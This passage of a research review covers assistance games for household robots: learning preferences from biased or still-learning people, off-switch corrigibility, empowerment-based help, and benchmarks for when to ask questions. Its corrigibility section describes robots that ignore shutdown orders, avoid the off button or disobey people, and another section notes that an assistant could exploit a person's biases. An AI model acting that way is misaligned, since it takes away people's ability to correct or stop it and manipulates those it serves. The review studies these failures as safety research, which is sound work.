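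In simulations with a robot arm, correcting the starting belief in this way improved the reward over a standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen scene. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because a person who looks at one feature reveals nothing about how to balance it against the others. Adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it worse.

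Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected belief and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward function, and each made the other more effective. The explanations probably helped more than they had in simulation because real people don't attend to everything, whereas the simulated person did unless told otherwise.

Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, found their purpose clearer, and reported a lower workload. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having explanations. One participant liked balancing the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

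The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to work out. A robot that wrongly lists a feature as neglected discards good information. Merker and colleagues also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. The results therefore show that people can convey a known goal this way, which is easier than working out what they want.

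### People with unknown biases

A tourist planning a day out rejects a museum across town. She may dislike museums, or she may be reluctant to change a route she has already sketched. A robot that considers only the first explanation will stop suggesting museums, including one next door to her hotel.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* handles this by treating both the person's preferences and her biases as hidden. The assistant suggests a step, she decides whether to take it, and her response changes its belief about both. In the paper's model, she first thinks of her own best step and then switches to the assistant's with probability

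1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better the suggestion looks to her and β is how reliably she picks the better option. The assistant plans by tree search over both the preferences and the biases, which gives credit to suggestions whose acceptance or rejection would be informative. This makes the assistant an integrated planner, although its queries take the form of advice.

The experiments used simulated people. In one, they chose from 100 places to visit, and about half of the people refused to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 interactions, the assistant's advice led to better trips than any of the alternatives, which included learning the preferences first and then planning the trip without the person. When the assistant could also change the plan directly, it did better than the alternatives after eight interactions. Versions that assumed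 everyone or no one had this bias against distant places did worse than the version that inferred whether each person had it.

In another experiment, a simulated manager who was too optimistic or pessimistic about demand decided how much stock to produce. The manager scored 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A two-phase agent that watched for a while and then took over scored 165.6, while a program that knew the true reward function scored 187.6. But the advice required the manager to act at all 50 steps. When the manager could give only a little time, automating from the start was better.

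Advice does well partly because a person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas an automated mistake takes effect. That protection fails if her bias makes her accept bad suggestions. The paper also warns that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them. Its model of how people decide was correct except for the unknown quantities, but it wouldn't be for real people. The paper cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't always separate a person's preferences from her biases.

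### People who are still finding out what they like

Suppose Alice has never tried rhubarb pie. She can't reliably answer questions about rhubarb until she has eaten some, so the robot may have to bake before it asks. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple version of this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options with unknown average rewards, from which someone chooses repeatedly. Here Alice requests a pie each week, the robot bakes that pie or a different one, and she finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees her requests but not how much she likes each pie.

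If Alice already knew her tastes and usually requested her favourite, the robot could bake whatever she had requested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes. This strategy can fail if she is still learning what she likes. One bad rhubarb pie may put her off rhubarb for good, and the robot will then keep baking apple because she keeps requesting it.

Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this if Alice most often requests whichever pie has been best on average so far. In most weeks the robot bakes her most frequent request, but it occasionally makes each of the others, at longer and longer intervals. She keeps learning about every pie, while the share of weeks spent on worse pies shrinks towards zero.

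A person who chooses badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose Alice either likes a pie or doesn't. If she likes it, she requests the same kind again, and otherwise she switches to another kind at random. Alone, she never settles on one kind, because even her favourite sometimes disappoints her. But a robot that knows her habit can infer from each request exactly whether she liked the last pie, so it can do as well as an ideal learner who tastes the pies directly. Someone with a cleverer strategy bases each request on many past pies, so a single request may reveal much less.

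The paper also gives a minimum for how much her requests must reveal. If there are N pies and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the requests must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which pie is best. With four pies and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. However good the robot is, it can't make up for requests that carry less.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot trained to help changed the total reward as follows:

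| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are good or uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

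With the robot's help, the person who simply stayed or switched improved the most and did almost as well as the near-optimal learner did alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training, since an ideal robot could just do what she asked. When the robot had the wrong model, its help made results worse in four of the five cases.

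In a variant where the robot either acted or let the person act, training produced a three-stage policy. The robot first tried all the options so the person could learn about them, then watched what she chose, and finally picked her apparent favourite itself. Its early actions were useful only because they made her later choices more informative. A two-phase agent would ask Alice about rhubarb too soon, before she had learned whether she likes it.

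The simulated people followed simple rules, and only what they had learned carried over from one round to the next. The study therefore shows that a robot needs to know how people learn, but it doesn't show which of these rules, if any, real people follow.

### People who teach the robot

A person may also choose an action to show the robot what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The target shape needs either two more blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot initially assigns an 80% probability to the other shape.

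Suppose the robot assumes she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the mixed shape could start with either block, so seeing her place one at the side raises the probability of her true goal only from 20% to about 33%. The robot therefore puts the next block on top, which spoils the shape she wants. If she starts on top instead, the robot completes the mixed shape. Neither first move gets her what she wants, however rational the robot believes her to be.

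The paper's *pragmatic-pedagogic* method has the robot assume that she foresees this misunderstanding. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would start on top, because that would leave no doubt. From a block at the side, the robot therefore concludes with certainty, after one move, that she wants both there. The calculation takes little more time than planning for a known goal.

The method gives an optimal result if every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for her. It also assumes that she reasons almost perfectly about how the robot will interpret her. If she wants the mixed shape but happens to start at the side, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal. According to the paper, this robot still responds more to her actions, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is plausible if she learns which signal stands for which goal, but the tests involved no people.

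### Does uncertainty keep a robot open to correction?

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Assistance games seem to offer this for free. In a 2017 paper called *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues considered a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If u is what the action is worth to her and switching off is worth nothing, then

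E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Suppose that rearranging Alice's kitchen has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 points on average. Proposing it first is worth 6 on average, because she will stop the robot if she dislikes the idea. The off switch works like a query, and the robot leaves it alone because her answer adds 4 points on average.

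The robot will therefore stop deferring to the person when her answer would no longer change its decision. Suppose it is 95% sure she will like the new arrangement and knows that she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If she says "stop", there is still a 68% chance that she would like it, so the robot carries on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists well-calibrated uncertainty in the robot and sufficiently rational orders from the person as the conditions for deference. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that a robot with a good model can serve an imperfect person better by sometimes disobeying her.

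*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes other assumptions of the game. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot told to switch off after its first proposal does better by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "off" fixes this. Questions also take her time and leave the robot idle while she thinks, so it will sometimes act without asking. The post argues that such failures are fairly mild, because the robot tends to pause and is unlikely to do what she has just rejected.

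*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a serious failure caused by a programming mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action regardless of what it believes about θ or what anyone tells it, even if ordered to shut down. In 5% of all cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the person can make up in the other cases.

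The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but its model of what θ means is wrong. The off-switch result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct given its evidence. Carey notes that a shutdown button is meant for situations in which such assumptions have failed.

Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders restores a positive average of 0.9, but only if it can't avoid the place where the button works. A faulty robot will avoid that place if it can. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose also fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit.

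Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot test its model of the person by obeying for a trial period, then act for itself only if the model has predicted the person's orders well. Carey objects that a robot that can't tell two actions apart may pass this test and still do the wrong one. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that the robot use several models of the person, which would make it slower to dismiss an order. This helps if one of the models is roughly right. Every safeguard depends on some part of the system working, but a small shutdown module is much easier to check than a complete model of human values.

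*Human Control* (2023) found that no algorithm yet gave a system reason to accept corrections across a plausible range of toy examples. Later work no longer relies on the robot's uncertainty to protect the off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes keeping a working off switch one of the agent's values. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this kind of approach as one that ranks the agent's values and doesn't require the agent to be unsure of what people want. It also reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that even a well-meaning agent may resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't.

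An emergency stop should work regardless of what the robot believes about the person. A planner that treats "stop" as just another answer will weigh it against its other beliefs, as it reasonably would with a preference about pie.

### Helping without learning the preferences

A robot can avoid the harm caused by a wrong model of what someone wants by not using such a model. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a robot to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much her present action influences what happens later. Suppose she picks one of two doors with equal probability. If both are locked, she stays in the same room either way, so her choice carries no information about where she will be. Unlocking both raises this to one bit, so the robot can help her without knowing which room she wants.

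The objective adds up this influence over time:

E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …]

where Iₜ is the number of bits that her action at step t carries about a later state. A neural network learns to estimate these values by comparing what usually follows each action, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to raise them. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person. The proof assumes that she can reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The average covers all those goals, so it promises nothing about the particular one she has.

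The paper tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated a human player:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the partner's lead without a model of the recipe. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the version that inferred the reward did only slightly better than a random robot in the asymmetric kitchen, no better in the ring-shaped one and much worse in the cramped one. A stronger version might have matched the method.

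The method needs to see the person's actions and learns by trial and error, and the paper didn't test it with real people. The paper also points out that whoever runs the robot must decide whose empowerment to increase, and that reversing one sign would make the method reduce someone's influence instead.

A more serious problem with preserving options is that people often want to give them up. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel less, which an assistant shouldn't try to prevent. Filling a pie crust also gives up options, on a smaller scale, because it rules out every other filling. A robot that values only Alice's options has a reason to keep the crust empty and no reason to ask her which pie she wants.

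## Do current tests measure the right thing?

A robot that asks about everything can get nearly every task right and still be a nuisance. A test therefore has to count questions as well as mistakes, and its designers have to decide how heavily to weigh a question against a mistake when ranking agents. Most tests also use simulated users, so their results depend on how closely those users behave like real people.

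### PACT: helping the same person for days

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that helps a simulated person around the house for several days. Each day has twelve one-hour steps, and in each step the person begins an activity made up of several tasks. The robot observes the first task and works out how to help with the rest. In the easier version, the activity has three tasks, all of which involve moving objects, and the robot gets a written description of the first. In the harder version, the activity has five tasks of any kind, and the robot sees only a video of the first.

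The robot first guesses what the person is trying to do, then what help they need. For each guess, a language model lists the possibilities and a trained filter removes the unlikely ones. The robot can ask one question about each guess before it acts, up to a daily limit. The simulated person immediately gives the correct answer. At the end of each day, the researchers use that day's feedback to retrain the filters and the rule for when to ask.

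The main version learns when to ask by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

| | Its guess was good enough | Its guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 1 | −1 |
| Asks | −c | 1 − c |

Here c is the penalty for asking a question. If p is the probability that the guess is good enough, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for not asking and 1 − p − c for asking. A robot that considers only this reward should ask when p is below (2 − c) ÷ 3. Even if c is zero, it should stop asking once it is two-thirds sure, because a correct result earns no reward when it follows an unnecessary question. The robot therefore learns to be more reluctant to ask than the penalty c alone would justify.

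He and colleagues compared this version with seven other ways of deciding when to ask, and with robots that never ask. They used ten simulated people and five homes, and in some tests the person, the home or both changed from day to day. Robots that could ask were generally better at identifying the help needed, especially in the harder version. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a robot that asks receives the right answer.

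The comparison between the robots that ask is more informative. One that followed a prompt with two examples was highly accurate but asked the most questions. The main version, and another trained to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, were accurate and asked fewer. Both often asked many questions at first and fewer as they learned about the person. A robot prompted to reason about its own uncertainty asked few questions and was less accurate on average, but on several later days it scored well on the measure that combines accuracy and number of questions.

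### The score can decide the winner

That score is called *clarification utility*:

U = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

This equals the number of correct steps divided by the total number of steps and questions, so each question counts as an extra step in which the robot achieved nothing. A simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed price for each question:

score = accuracy − price × questions per step

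Suppose agent A has an accuracy of 0.9 and asks 0.5 questions per step, while agent B has an accuracy of 0.7 and asks 0.1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification utility | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Score at a price of 0.1 per question | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Score at a price of 0.5 per question | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Agent B scores higher on clarification utility, but agent A scores higher under any fixed penalty below 0.5 per interruption. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much an interruption is assumed to burden the person.

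Clarification utility contains a price too, though the formula hides it. Multiplying both sides by 1 + questions per step and rearranging gives

U = accuracy − U × questions per step

An additional question therefore raises an agent's score only if it adds more than U correct steps on average, which means more than 0.60 for A and 0.64 for B. This threshold is higher for a better robot, but there is no obvious reason why a person would mind a question more because the robot is good at its job. The formula also gives 0.5 to a robot that asks one question per step and is always right, and 0.51 to one that never asks and is right 51% of the time. Ranking the second robot higher might be reasonable for fetching cups, but not for sorting someone's medicines.

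It is also not entirely clear what the asking rate measures. The formula counts questions per step, but He and colleagues describe the rate in their results as the percentage of hourly steps with a question. A robot that asks two questions in the same hour would score better under the second definition. The researchers acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare methods across a range of penalties for asking the user questions. In their trivia test with the smallest model, REVOIR did best at any penalty above 0.008 per question, or above 0.002 per question or correction when the user could correct a wrong answer. Readers can choose the penalty that suits their use, but someone still has to determine what it is.

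### What questions cost real people

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured the burden of questions from a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot may need to ask how to pick up an unfamiliar food. In an online study, participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two. They included 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them and three occupational therapists imitating patients. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others asked participants to explain why the robot had dropped or missed the food. In some rounds, participants also had to add numbers or transcribe a video. After each question, they rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort, and the researchers used the ratings to predict how workload builds up over a series of questions.

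They then scored simulated robots by 0.7 × success − 0.3 × increase in workload. With workload predictions based on people without limitations, a robot that asked about every food scored 0.59 and one that never asked scored 0.35. With predictions based on the other participants, the scores were 0.36 and 0.35. Each robot's success rate at picking up food was the same in both comparisons, so asking lost its large advantage only because the predicted workload changed. The size of that change is uncertain, because the second set of predictions is based on 17 people and the two groups' average workload ratings were close, at 0.36 and 0.40 out of 1.

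Nineteen people then tried a real robot arm that asked only when the likely benefit outweighed the predicted workload. It was 26% more successful than a robot that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than one that always asked. The one participant with a serious mobility limitation reported little burden from any of the robots. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person may be used to asking others for help. The robot asked for help with picking up food, but researchers could measure the burden of preference questions the same way.

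The timing of a question changes the kind of burden it causes. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied away objects while wearing smart glasses that let a robot see what they saw. The robot asked about the objects during the tidying in one condition and afterwards in another. In a third, people decided for themselves what to teach it.

| Rating from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards | Person decides what to teach |
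|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

Asking afterwards spared people some interruption but made them recall what they had been doing. The evidence that it interrupted them less is weak, since the test across all three conditions wasn't significant. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, while some others wanted to finish first. Participants were aged 19 to 33. The robot never used their answers to help them, so they rated the burden of the questions without seeing any benefit.

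Even within a task, some moments are better for interrupting people than others. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working at a computer took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious when the system interrupted them in the middle of a task than when it waited for a natural break. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people found a robot that asked about their goals helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to interact with.

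The number of questions can also be a misleading measure of how much effort they require. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared three ways of finding out how people wanted an assistive robot to behave: a questionnaire, choices between pairs of settings, and free comments on videos of the robot. People found commenting much less demanding than choosing between pairs, which could take 153 comparisons. An open question may take more effort to answer than one comparison, but it can replace dozens of comparisons.

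### How well simulated users replace people

Simulated users are the only practical way to compare many designs quickly. Researchers can repeat the same conversation thousands of times and check the result against preferences they wrote themselves. Testing PACT's eight ways of asking with real people would have meant recruiting volunteers to spend days with each one.

The simulated people in PACT come from an earlier project, which compared their daily plans with those of real people. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the plans of simulated people with matching profiles scored 0.81, compared with 0.55 for a general-purpose prompt. Participants who read about the simulated people's behaviour also picked out the same individual 76% of the time. These checks support the daily routines, but they don't test whether people would answer the robot's questions as the simulation does. Nguyen-Hien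 and colleagues came closer to checking this for their trivia test, where human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer.

The largest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It gave the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, to 451 people and 31 language models, all playing customers of the same software agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. People often gave information in fragments, and 29% of their messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The models tended to supply details before the agent asked and to stay polite when it made mistakes, so they give an agent little practice at asking good questions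 of a terse, irritated customer.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Telling one model to reveal information gradually and show frustration made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

τ-bench's automatic scoring was another problem. It checks whether the agent left the company's database in exactly the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures.

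*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users don't always make tasks easier than real people do. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated shopper. Its success rate fell from 60% with the simulated shopper to 39.0% with people on another group of tasks. Chance probably explains some of the first result. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so the agent may have failed all five runs of a few tasks through bad luck.

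Simulated users also represented some groups better than others. Simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With the same agent, replacing the Claude model that simulated the shopper with a newer one raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Methods for checking simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, stopping too early or forgetting requirements. Three existing sets of checks caught five or six of the ten, and a fourth caught none. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, a fault that changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but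 the researchers had designed them with such faults in mind. When they used these checks to compare six simulators with 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching general behaviour and matching individual users.

None of the ten faults involves slow replies or growing annoyance with questions. In PACT, the simulated person answers the last question of the day as promptly and truthfully as the first. The person's activities change from hour to hour, but they never change their mind after answering. The human studies on τ-bench can't fill this gap, because the participants played customers whose goals the researchers had written and had no preferences of their own to discover or reconsider.

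### What a test of integrated planning needs

Even with a perfectly realistic user, a test of integrated planning needs periods when the person can't be reached. It also has to reward finishing sooner, so that useful work during those periods counts.

Tests should include some physical steps that help with several possible goals. The most revealing steps are preparations that no single goal requires, such as thawing both cherries and blueberries before knowing which pie the person wants. Making a crust is less revealing because both pies need one, so an agent that plans for one pie and replans later may make it anyway.

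Other steps must be impossible to undo, or the robot can guess and let Alice correct it. Asking must also lower the score, preferably by an amount based on measurements of real people, or the robot can simply ask about everything. Existing tests have some of these features:

| Test | Person sometimes doesn't answer | Rewards preparing for an answer | Steps that can't be undone | Asking lowers the score |
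|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAPT*, the simulated kitchen | No | No | Some, such as pouring | No |
| PACT | No | No | Mistakes count only in the hour they happen | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues' test of corrections | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *AssistanceZero*, the building game | The assistant can't ask | The assistant can't ask | No, since players can break blocks | The assistant can't ask |

None of the current tests compares an integrated planner with a replanning agent that is otherwise identical. That comparison is essential because an integrated planner can win for reasons unrelated to how it plans. REVOIR's success in *ADAPT*, for instance, came partly from how it stored its beliefs. Both agents should use the same language model, beliefs and candidate questions, and differ only in whether they consider future answers when choosing the next step.

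Researchers should also report results separately for tasks that reward looking ahead. In the timed pie example, an integrated planner scored 8.5 points and a replanning agent scored 4.5. If only one task in ten were like that and the agents tied on the rest, the average difference would be 0.4 points. The other tasks would still be a useful check, because if the integrated planner also wins when Alice is always available and every mistake is easy to fix, its advantage probably comes from something other than planning ahead.

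A more direct test is to change only what the robot knows about future answers. In one version, the robot learns at noon that Alice will be home at six. In the other, it learns that she won't be reachable until the next day, after the pie is due. An integrated planner should make the crust only in the first version, while a replanning agent should do the same thing at noon in both. Researchers could use this test on a language model without knowing how it makes decisions.

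Simulated users could handle most of these comparisons. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend following them with tests on people, using a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents keep the same ranking. For a household robot, participants should choose their own meals and be free to ignore a question or change their minds. They should also eat what the robot makes, so they can judge whether the questions were worth answering.
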